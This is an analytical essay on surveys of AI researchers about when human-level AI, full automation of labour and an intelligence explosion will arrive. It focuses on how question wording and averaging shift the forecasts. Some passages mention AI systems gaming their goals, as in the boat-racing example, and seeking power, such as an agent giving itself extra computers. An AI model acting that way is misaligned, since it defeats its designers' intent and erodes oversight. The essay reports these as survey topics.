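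Another assumption is that the chance of explosive progress after HLMI is the same whether HLMI comes early or late. Researchers who expect HLMI soon may also expect faster progress afterwards. Suppose half of researchers give HLMI a 70% chance by 2041 and explosive progress a 35% chance within two years of HLMI, and the other half give 6% and 5%. Multiplying the average answers, 38% and 20%, gives 7.6%, but multiplying each group's answers before averaging gives 12.4%. The calculation here cannot account for any such link because AI Impacts published the HLMI forecast as an average and the explosion forecasts as medians.

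Mixing an average with medians also introduces errors. In 2016, the middle half of the answers for two years extended much further above the median of 20% than below it, so the mean was probably higher than the median. For thirty years, the mean was probably lower than the median of 80%, since an answer can be at most 20 points above 80% but up to 80 points below it. These two errors would partly cancel out. The straight lines add a smaller error because the real curves bend between the known points.

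The HLMI forecast also assumes no major disruption to science, so the estimate does too.

The 16% estimate dates from 2023, and about a third of it comes from the possibility that HLMI arrives by 2027. If that year passes without HLMI and the rest of the forecast stays in proportion, the estimate falls to (9.8% + 0.4%) / 0.9, or about 11%. But researchers may revise the rest of their forecast. Respondents in December 2024 had moved their date for HLMI another five years earlier.

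### Researchers who think self-improvement has begun

Cybernews polled 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech.ro, 26.2% said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, already exists. Another 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. Only 2.9% said it would never happen.

The 26.2% is only about 27 people. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random from the whole field, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 35%. An online poll is unlikely to be close to a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger. To qualify, respondents had to have published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning. This included preprints, which other specialists may not have reviewed.

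The answer also depends on the definition. Playtech.ro describes recursive self-improvement as needing little human intervention once it is under way, but sets no minimum speed. Someone could say that it already exists because AI systems write part of the code for their successors, even if each generation takes as long to build as the last. That would not qualify as an intelligence explosion under any of ESPAI's three questions.

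The respondents' answers on superintelligence suggest that many see the difference. Cybernews defined superintelligence as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, and only 5.9% said that it already exists. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore believe that AI can improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. Of all respondents, 20.6% expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years.

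Cybernews also asked whether a system capable of self-improvement could plausibly pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of those who answered, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not plausible at all. As with ESPAI's question about what a feedback loop "could" do, the answers don't give the probability that it will happen. Researchers who put the chance of such a risk at 5% and at 60% might both reasonably call it plausible.

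## What do researchers expect AI systems to do by 2043?

In the 2023 ESPAI, about four in five researchers thought it likely that by 2043 some of the most advanced AI systems would talk like human experts on most topics. About as many expected some systems to find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The aggregate forecasts also gave 37 of the survey's 39 individual tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2043. The other two are in mathematics. These answers date from October 2023, and AI systems have since done some of the tasks.

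### Traits of the most advanced systems

Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that often come up in discussions of AI risk. The traits cover what systems can do, how predictable or trustworthy they are, how far they direct themselves, and how easily users can jailbreak them (get them to break their rules). Respondents rated how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 would have each trait, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Each trait received between 649 and 667 ratings. Grace and colleagues discuss five of the traits individually.

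| Trait | Answers |
|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% likely or very likely |
| Talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% likely or very likely |
| Frequently behave in ways that surprise humans | 69.1% likely or very likely |
| Can be trusted to explain their actions accurately | Median: even chance (40–60%) |
| Take actions to attain power | Median: below even chance |

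The median answer was at least "even chance" for all of the eleven traits except attaining power. Each trait received about 650 answers, so the percentages have a margin of error of three or four points. The first two traits are therefore effectively tied, and the third is clearly lower.

No more than 55% of respondents chose "very likely" for any trait, according to Grace and colleagues. Nearly 18% gave AI systems an even chance or less of finding unexpected ways to achieve goals, so at least 27% must have chosen only "likely" for that trait.

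Some of the traits do not require a very capable system. A program that can only play a boat-racing game has found an unexpected way to achieve its goal if it scores more points by circling through the same targets than by finishing the race. Talking like an expert also requires less ability than doing an expert's work. HLMI would be able to talk like an expert, so anyone who expects HLMI by 2043 should expect this trait too. But a system could have this trait without being HLMI, which is why four in five researchers could think the trait likely when the aggregate forecast for HLMI by 2043 was only about 42%.

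One respondent might take "take actions to attain power" to mean a software agent giving itself access to more computers than its task needs, while another might picture an AI system trying to take over a government. The first is much easier to imagine by 2043, and the answers do not show which one respondents had in mind. Grace and colleagues found no consensus on this trait, but they consider it notable that respondents thought it the least likely, because power-seeking is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause human extinction.

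### One system is enough

A trait counts as present in 2043 if "at least some" state-of-the-art systems have it. This makes the probabilities higher than they would be for a typical system. If there are k systems, and each has probability p of having a trait independently of the others, the probability that at least one has it is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each of twenty systems independently had a 5% chance of having the trait, the chance that at least one had it would be 64%. A respondent could therefore answer "likely" while expecting nearly all systems to lack the trait. Real systems would not be independent, because companies use similar methods and train on similar data. If either all twenty had the trait or none did, the probability would stay at 5%. Most respondents probably didn't calculate this, but anyone who took the wording seriously should have given a higher probability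 than they would for a typical system.

The wording makes the low answers on power more striking. A 40% chance that at least one of twenty independent systems would take actions to attain power implies only about a 2.5% chance for each system.

Another question in the same survey was about typical systems. Grace and colleagues asked 912 respondents whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. They explained that this meant the system correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people could understand. The explanation had to be correct, but the decision did not. Of those who answered, 26% said this was very unlikely, 35% unlikely, 20% an even chance, 15% likely and 5% very likely. (AI Impacts gives 5% for "very unlikely" on its website, which is probably a misprint, since the five figures then add up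 to only 80%.)

The median answer for 2028 was "unlikely", compared with "even chance" for systems that can be trusted to explain their actions in 2043. But the 2028 question was about typical systems, while the 2043 question was about at least some systems. That change would raise the answers even if researchers expected no progress in making AI easier to understand, though they may have expected some. For example, a company might build one system that explains itself well for use in hospitals, while most other systems remain as hard to understand as before.

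### Dates for individual tasks

None of the five traits in the table is about a system improving its own design. The task questions are more closely related to this, because several of them cover parts of AI research.

A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to, even if no such system exists yet. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent about four tasks, collected around 250 estimates per task, and combined them as they did for HLMI.

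Researchers expected most of the tasks to be feasible soon. The aggregate forecasts gave several of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and writing a song that experienced listeners could not tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. The forecasts also gave at least a 50% chance that within ten years AI could fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee.

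Six tasks took longer. (In the preprint, the authors wrote that all but four tasks would be feasible within ten years, although they listed six exceptions. Grace and colleagues corrected the number in the journal version.)

| Task | Years from 2023 | Year it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world and write them as equations | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 12 | 2035 |
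| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 19 | 2042 |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 | 2050 |

Only publishable theorems and solving an open problem reach a 50% chance after 2043, but respondents thought both were possible by then. If the chance of each rises in a straight line from 0% in 2023 to 50% in the year shown, it would be about 45% for publishable theorems and 37% for an open problem by 2043. The machine-learning paper reaches 50% in 2042, so its chance by 2043 is only slightly above one half, not much higher than the chance of publishable theorems.

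The wiring task is hard in a different way from the others because the AI has to do physical work in a new house, where conditions are less predictable and wiring mistakes can cause fires. It gets only a one-sentence description of the job and the same information about the house that an electrician would get. Folding laundry is physical too, but a shop can give a robot the same table and similar clothes every day.

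### How the task dates have changed

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys and later for 11. Grace and colleagues tested each change among the respondents who were asked to name a year for each probability. Seven changes were statistically significant at the 5% level, all towards earlier dates. If opinion had not changed, 32 tests would have produced one or two significant results on average.

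The clearest change was for writing a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. The average estimated time until AI has a 50% chance of being able to do this fell by about six years, with a 95% confidence interval of two to ten years. About one year of that drop is the time that passed between the surveys. The estimated time until AI could routinely prove publishable theorems barely changed, although the confidence interval ran from seven years shorter to seven years longer. Respondents had seen chatbots write fluent prose in the year between the surveys, which may explain why the estimate for the novel changed more, but the survey cannot show that this was the reason.

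However, when Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the first ESPAI in 2016, 15 had moved later and 3 had moved earlier. Over the same period, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, even though HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task.

### From a machine-learning paper to an AI researcher

ESPAI includes forecasts for tasks that cover increasing amounts of an AI researcher's work, each done by AI without further help from people. The aggregate forecast gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 it would be feasible for AI to download an existing language model and fine-tune it, or train it further, to improve its score on a chosen test. The corresponding years were 2035 for replicating a published study and 2042 for carrying out a new one.

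Before answering the question about FAOL, ESPAI respondents estimated when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They gave truck driving a 50% chance of being fully automatable by about 2035. Grace and colleagues' chart of forecast dates places surgeon and AI researcher after the open mathematics problem, so neither reaches a 50% chance before 2050.

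Researchers therefore expect a gap of at least eight years between an AI that can write a good machine-learning paper and one that can do everything an AI researcher does. Part of the gap makes sense because someone else supplies the research question in the paper-writing task, and deciding which questions are worth asking is one of the hardest parts of research. A researcher also supervises students, reviews other people's work and negotiates how to share limited computing power.

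The definitions also differ on cost. The definition for occupations requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the definition of a feasible task has no cost requirement. If an AI could write a publishable paper but needed ten million dollars of computing power each time, the task would be feasible, but almost nobody would use the system and it would do little to speed up research. For an intelligence explosion, the date when AI research becomes cheap to automate matters more than the date when an AI first writes a publishable paper.

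Even so, the two forecasts seem inconsistent. HLMI, forecast for 2047, includes every task in AI research, so AI researchers should be automatable by then, not several years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent gave both dates. The same mismatch appears between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, which suggests that people give later dates when they think about jobs.

Among researchers who had to name a year, the average predicted time until their own job could be fully automated also fell by about 22 years between 2022 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9 to 35 years, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but there is little doubt that the predicted time fell. It fell by about six years for surgeons and hardly changed for truck drivers.

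Respondents still tended to think that jobs like theirs would be among the last to be automated. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be one of the last to become fully automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Researchers know the difficulties of their own work better than those of nursing or plumbing, which could make their own work seem harder to automate. They may also be right, because research involves finding out things nobody knows yet, and that is hard to learn from examples.

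### A Millennium Prize problem by 2040

ESPAI's hardest mathematical task is to solve one problem from a list of long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems since 2000. The forecast for this task is 2050, three years later than the one for HLMI. The two forecasts are consistent because HLMI only has to be better than human workers, and human mathematicians have failed to solve the listed problems for decades.

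The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The experts disagreed about whether this was probable. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

The straight line from ESPAI's forecast gives about a 31% chance that AI will solve an open problem by 2040. That is close to the 25th percentile of LEAP's answers, so ESPAI's respondents on average gave AI a lower chance than most of LEAP's experts did. LEAP's condition is easier to meet in one way, because AI only has to give substantial help, while ESPAI requires it to work without people once it has the list of problems. A mathematician who used an AI system to find the key step in a proof could satisfy LEAP's condition but not ESPAI's. ESPAI's condition is easier in another way, because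 its list also includes open problems that carry no Millennium Prize.

Timing probably also matters. LEAP started in 2025, after two years in which AI systems became much better at mathematics. If ESPAI's respondents had answered at the same time, they might well have given an earlier date.

### Effects on society

LEAP's experts also forecast AI's overall effect on society by 2040. The median expert expected it to be comparable to that of a technology of the century, such as electricity or the car. An effect that large would not require an intelligence explosion. Electricity changed almost every industry, but it did so over several decades and did not make technological progress ten times faster within a few years. The median forecast is therefore consistent with the rough estimate of a 16% chance of explosive progress by 2043, since someone who gives an event a one-in-six chance will not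 usually include it in their central forecast.

ESPAI has no equivalent question about the size of AI's effects by 2043, but Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years, to 2053. The spread of false information, including fake videos, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion was second at 79%. The share was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worse economic inequality.

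In most of these cases, people use AI to do harm, or AI does harm without trying to gain power. Another development was AI systems with the wrong goals gaining a lot of power and leaving people with less say in decisions. It ranked tenth of the eleven by extreme concern, although more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. This matches the answers about traits, where respondents thought attaining power was the least likely trait. But those answers were about likelihood, whereas people can be very concerned about something because it is likely or because it would be terrible. Grace and colleagues point out that their data cannot separate these two reasons.

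## How much do the answers depend on wording and calculation?

The wording of a question and the choice of which answers to combine can each move a forecast by decades. The type of curve that analysts fit to the answers makes little difference. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who gave a probability of HLMI by 2043 put it at 35% on average. Another group named the years by which HLMI would reach given probabilities, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2040, so it is above 50% for 2043. Respondents who gave a probability of FAOL by 2043 put it at 12% on average. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so these groups should have had much the same opinions.

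The 35% and 12% come from the raw answers in Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* They are the most direct figures for 2043 in the series because 2043 was one of the years in the question, so they didn't require fitting a curve.

### From three answers to one curve

The analysts clean the data before they fit a curve to each respondent's three year-probability pairs and average the curves. A few respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, such as 30% within ten years and 20% within twenty, which is impossible because anything that happens within ten years also happens within twenty. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues removed these answers, along with incomplete ones and ones without a usable number, for a total of roughly 8% of the answers about dates. They also corrected obvious slips, such as changing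 "2033" to 10 where the form asked for a number of years, and they entered "never" as 100 million years.

They then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are a family of curves that start at 0% and rise towards 100%. Two numbers determine each curve: the shape, k, and the scale, θ, which stretches the curve along the time axis. For a shape of 3, the probability that the event has happened within t years is:

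F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ) × [1 + t/θ + (t/θ)²/2]

The analysts choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's three stated probabilities and the curve's probabilities at the same points.

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, answer in 2023. Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance within 4 years, a 50% chance within 10 and a 90% chance within 20. Ben gives the same probabilities for 20, 50 and 100 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 3 passes within one percentage point of all their answers if its scale is 3.75 years for Ana and 18.75 years for Ben.

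| Year | Ana's curve | Ben's curve | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | under 1% | 5% |
| 2033 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 2043 | 90% | 9% | 50% |
| 2053 | 99% | 22% | 60% |
| 2073 | over 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 2123 | over 99% | 90% | 95% |

The mean curve reaches 50% in 2043, although Ana thinks HLMI will almost certainly exist by then and Ben thinks it almost certainly won't. Ana's own 50% year is 2033 and Ben's is 2073, so the median is halfway between them, in 2053. The two methods therefore give dates ten years apart from the same answers.

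Ana's curve has almost finished rising by 2043, so nearly all of the later rise in the mean has to come from Ben's. The mean takes another 30 years to go from 50% to 75%. In a real survey, the respondents with the longest timelines slow the upper part of the mean curve in the same way.

Averaging the years themselves would be much worse, because some people write "never". In 2023, among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years, but Adamczewski reports a mean of about 784,000 years.

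### Naming a year or naming a probability

Half of ESPAI's respondents give probabilities for fixed years, and the other half estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent answers in the same format throughout the survey.

People give later forecasts when asked how likely something is by a given year than when asked in what year it will reach a given probability. In the 2023 survey reported by Grace and colleagues, the forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2057 for the group given years and in 2040 for the group given probabilities. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two groups equal weight.

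The raw answers show the same effect before anyone fits or averages a curve. The table gives the median answers from 2023.

| Version | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 20 and 50 years | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 for FAOL) | 10%, 30% and 50% | 0%, 2% and 10% |

The median respondent who named years put even odds of HLMI 20 years away, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put them 40 years away. (The last fixed date for HLMI is 40 years because of a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire. AI Impacts kept it so that later answers would be comparable.)

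The effect also appears in forecasts about a single job. Adamczewski looked at when machines could fully replace retail salespeople. Among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. If the version of the question made no difference, about 85% of the respondents who gave a probability for 2043 would have answered 50% or higher. Their median answer was 50%, so as many as half of them could have answered below that.

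One possible reason is that fixed probabilities push people towards certainty. A respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can answer 1%, 2% and 5% for three fixed years. To express the same view in the fixed-probability version, they have to write "never" or a huge number beside the 90%, and some may write a more ordinary number such as 100 instead. The fixed years could also influence people by suggesting which dates are reasonable. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they combine them.

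The choice of version affects comparisons with surveys that used only one. Müller and Bostrom asked for years rather than probabilities, and in ESPAI that version produces earlier dates. Their median of 2040 might have been considerably later if they had asked for probabilities.

### Why jobs seem harder to automate than tasks

The forecasts for HLMI and FAOL differ even more, by 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024, although the two conditions are nearly the same.

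Chance cannot explain the gap between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), because the forecasts put FAOL more than fifty years later in all four waves. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so differences between them can't explain it either. Part of the gap comes from the calculation. Among respondents who named years in 2023, the median answers for a 50% chance were 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The mean curves widen that 50-year gap because more respondents think FAOL is extremely far away, and their low probabilities lower its mean curve.

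Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest of the gap. One is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who expect a war or a ban on AI research should give lower probabilities for FAOL. The average answers for 2043 were 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. But for disruption alone to account for the difference, respondents would have to give it a 65% chance of preventing full automation by 2043 (1 − 12.3/34.7). Few people are likely to believe that, so expected disruption can explain only a small part of the gap.

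Another suggested explanation is that people picture physical work when they think about jobs, but not when they think about tasks. This is probably part of the reason for the surgeon forecasts. It doesn't explain why respondents also expected the job of AI researcher, which is done mostly on computers, to be automatable later than HLMI. They also gave a very physical task, installing the wiring in a house, an even chance of being feasible by 2040.

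Respondents may also read FAOL as a question about adoption, although the questionnaire tells them to think about feasibility. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility based on test interviews in which researchers explained how they understood the survey as they took it. Specialists make the same mistake, as when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". But if most respondents read the job questions this way, their forecasts for ordinary jobs such as truck driving should be late too, because replacing millions of trucks takes a long time. Instead, they gave truck driving an even chance of being fully automatable by about 2035.

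The order of the questions could matter as well. Respondents reach the FAOL question right after estimating a date for an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable, so they have the hardest job they can think of in mind. People who answer the HLMI question get no such prompt, and might think of a typical task even though the definition covers every task. This explanation fits the early dates for truck drivers and the late ones for AI researchers, so it is perhaps the most promising.

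We can't tell from the surveys whether the order of the questions matters more than respondents misreading the FAOL question as being about adoption, because everyone who answers it sees the same questions first. AI Impacts could find out by giving the FAOL question on its own to a random half of respondents. It could also ask some of them afterwards whether they had been thinking about what machines could do or what employers would use.

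### Redoing the calculation

AI Impacts publishes the anonymised answers, so other people can repeat the analysis with different choices. Adamczewski did this for the 2023 survey. He changed the type of curve, replaced the mean with the median, and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast.

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
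| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His version of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The type of curve mattered least. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three points, and in at least 15% of cases the fit was extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere, although moving from 90% to nearly 100% is a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski tried a different measure of error, several other standard distributions, and flexible curves that pass through all three points. None of these changed the combined forecast much, probably because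 most of the original fits were acceptable.

Pooling the two questions can account for nearly all of the move in the 50% date from 2047 to Adamczewski's 2073. Linear interpolation between the dates in the table suggests that pooling while keeping the mean would put the date at about 2080. The real curves bend, so it would probably be a little earlier, close to 2073.

The choice between median and mean matters more at the two ends of the forecast. With the mean, the same straight lines put the pooled forecast at 20% in about 2037, compared with 2048 for the median. But the median makes the 80% date earlier, at 2103. A pooled mean curve would have to reach 80% between 2110, the date for HLMI, and 2843, the date for FAOL.

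The distribution of the FAOL answers explains why the mean and median differ so much. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which pulled the mean above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. By 2500, a majority thought FAOL was nearly certain, but enough people still gave low probabilities to keep the mean well below the median. The HLMI answers followed a milder version of this pattern and never split into two clusters.

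Statisticians often recommend another average, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The geometric mean fails on the ESPAI data because many people answer exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can decide the result. Adamczewski avoided this problem by replacing the most extreme probabilities with milder ones. To reproduce the ordinary mean, he had to treat every answer below about 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. So the published method gives little weight to the difference between "unlikely" and "almost impossible".

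Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly for convenience, since it gives the same result whether he takes it across probabilities or years. He is moderately confident about pooling the two questions. He argues that readers will remember a single date whatever analysts publish, so analysts should provide one that reflects both.

But if some FAOL respondents were thinking about adoption, pooling mixes dates for two different events, and the pooled date of 2073 applies to neither. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ widely. That is a fair point about consistency, but those two versions clearly ask about the same event, while the HLMI and FAOL questions may not. It seems better to report the HLMI and FAOL dates separately until someone has tested why they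 differ.

His other recommendation, to show the range of individual opinions instead of the confidence interval around the mean, is easier to accept. In his pooled forecast, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103. Some of that spread comes from the wording, because the pool includes people who answered different versions of the question.

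### A difference of nearly a million times

The most extreme wording effect in this area comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates in different ways how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. The answers differed by a factor of almost a million, enough to turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey method describes the procedure that produced the lower answers. Respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then gave their own estimates as "1 in X". Because the examples and the answer format both changed, either could have caused the drop. The examples show people how small a probability can be, and tiny probabilities are easier to write as "1 in X" than as percentages.

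ESPAI asks for percentages, and its median answers on extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power have been 5% or 10%. Katja Grace, who wrote the *FAQ*, doubts that respondents mean something thousands of times smaller. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that people who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher probabilities, even though they have presumably come across other unlikely events by then. This argument is weaker, because people already worried about AI may be more likely to think about it a lot.

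Smaller changes in wording had much smaller effects. In 2023, AI Impacts used three versions of its extinction question. The median was 5% for both the general version and the version limited to the next hundred years, but 10% for a version about people being unable to control AI. The last figure should be no higher than the general one, because that version covers only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. This inconsistency is a reason not to read much into small differences between medians.

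An effect like the one Karger and colleagues found is unlikely to matter much for forecasts of HLMI by 2043, because people who answer 30% or 50% are not struggling to express a tiny probability. It could matter more for the chance of AI vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, where many answers are close to zero.

### From answers to headlines

Readers usually learn about these forecasts from summaries. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that most readers see only the HLMI date, which is several decades earlier than the FAOL date.

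Press reports can also turn a probability into a yes or no. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the predictions of technology executives with a study of expert opinion. If experts give rapid progress a 25% chance on average, then the average expert does not expect it, but someone who reads only the headline won't learn that experts gave it a 25% chance.

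Forecasts about what a panel will decide are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its LEAP panel about scenarios such as "rapid AI progress" and about AGI, which in its question depends on whether most panellists agree that it exists. Suppose every member of a panel is sure that 20% of their colleagues will describe progress by 2030 as rapid and the rest will choose a slower description. They then think a majority verdict of "rapid" is almost impossible, but a reporter could easily write that experts see a 20% chance of rapid progress.

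### Which comparisons hold up

Changes over time are the most reliable results because AI Impacts has kept nearly all of its questions the same. If asking about fixed years leads people to forecast later dates, it should do so in every survey, so the effect should largely cancel out in comparisons between surveys.

Among respondents who named years, Grace and colleagues found that the average time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years between 2022 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), leaving out the most extreme answers. For FAOL it fell by 37.5 years (13 to 62). About one year of each drop is the time between the surveys. The shift towards earlier dates therefore appears whether people are asked about tasks (HLMI) or jobs (FAOL).

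The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. If asking about fixed years doubles every answer, it also doubles any change in the answers, so a survey that used only that wording would show a larger drop for the same change of opinion.

Very small changes in forecast dates between surveys mean little, even when the wording is identical. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, then as 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. Differences in calculation alone could therefore explain the one-year change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but not the thirteen-year shift that followed.

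The order of the tasks is also fairly reliable where the dates are far apart, since the tasks share one definition of feasibility and the same mix of question versions. Respondents expected AI to be able to fine-tune a language model well before it could write a publishable machine-learning paper, and there is no obvious way the wording could have caused that. The gap between writing the paper and replacing an AI researcher is much less reliable, because the first is a task and the second is a job, and the two questions were worded differently. That gap matters for an intelligence explosion, and the survey doesn't show how much of it would remain if the wording were the same.

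## Whose views do the surveys capture, and do groups differ?

ESPAI covers people who publish at leading AI venues and agree to fill out a 15-minute questionnaire. Of those contacted, 15% took part in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. The differences AI Impacts has measured between respondents and non-respondents seem too small to move the HLMI date by more than a year or so. The survey's coverage of the companies that build the most advanced systems is a bigger worry, because their researchers publish less than they used to. In interviews, those researchers take an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics do.

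### How AI Impacts finds its respondents

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 authors' names from papers published the previous year and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses didn't work. That left 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 answered at least one question, according to Grace and colleagues.

AI Impacts offered each respondent $50, or a donation of the same value, for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. It had first tested the offer in a small pilot, where the group that received it responded at a substantially higher rate than the group that didn't. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

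The response rate was lower in December 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations meant for people who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. AI Impacts then removed nearly a quarter of the responses because they came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. If mistaken invitations made up a similar share of the whole list, the response rate among the intended authors was still about 10%.

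These rates are normal for a survey of this kind. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. In that analysis, the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues used similar recruiting methods for a survey of AI researchers published in 2025, and 4% responded.

But a normal response rate can still give a misleading average. The size of the error depends on two things:

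error = (1 − r) × (R − N)

Here r is the response rate, R is the average answer of those who responded, and N is the average answer that the others would have given. Suppose respondents give HLMI by 2043 a 42% chance and non-respondents would have given it 32%. The survey's average is then 8.5 percentage points too high at a response rate of 15%, and 9 points too high at 10%. The fall in the response rate between 2023 and 2024 therefore makes little difference. The error depends mainly on how far the non-respondents' opinions differ from the respondents', which can't be inferred from the response rate.

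### Do people with strong views answer more often?

Critics of ESPAI usually point to self-selection. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, expert surveys may give too much weight to researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Another concern is that people who worry about catastrophe are more eager to take part. Overrepresenting either group would probably make the HLMI date too early, since both tend to think that very capable AI is coming.

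AI Impacts has replied mainly to the second version. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Recipients could still have guessed more about the topic, because the e-mail named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys. In 2022, AI Impacts tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. It saw no systematic effect on response rates, but this was not a careful experiment.

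In the 2023 survey, few people left once they saw the questions. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 answered nothing, and they could have seen at most the first three pages. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. The question people skipped most often asked how many years it would take until the job of AI researcher could be fully automated, and about 90% of those who saw it answered it. A larger share of respondents dropped out of the 2022 survey, which only 536 of 738 (73%) finished.

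AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", described in the questionnaire as having a particular interest in the subject. This gives a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI risk. If this group gave HLMI by 2043 a 70% chance and the average for all respondents was 42%, leaving the group out would lower the average to about 39%.

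Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of AI gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, the same as the whole sample. So people with a strong interest in AI risk cannot be the reason the median is as high as 5%. This comparison is less useful for HLMI dates, because a researcher excited about recent progress might be eager to answer questions about the future of AI without having thought much about its social effects.

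Some people also refuse for reasons connected with their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Twelve did, and two said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from research like this. One feared that it would help campaigns to slow AI down, or that long-term risks would draw attention away from present ones. Twelve replies are too few to show how common such refusals are, but they show that self-selection can work in both directions.

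### Differences between groups of researchers

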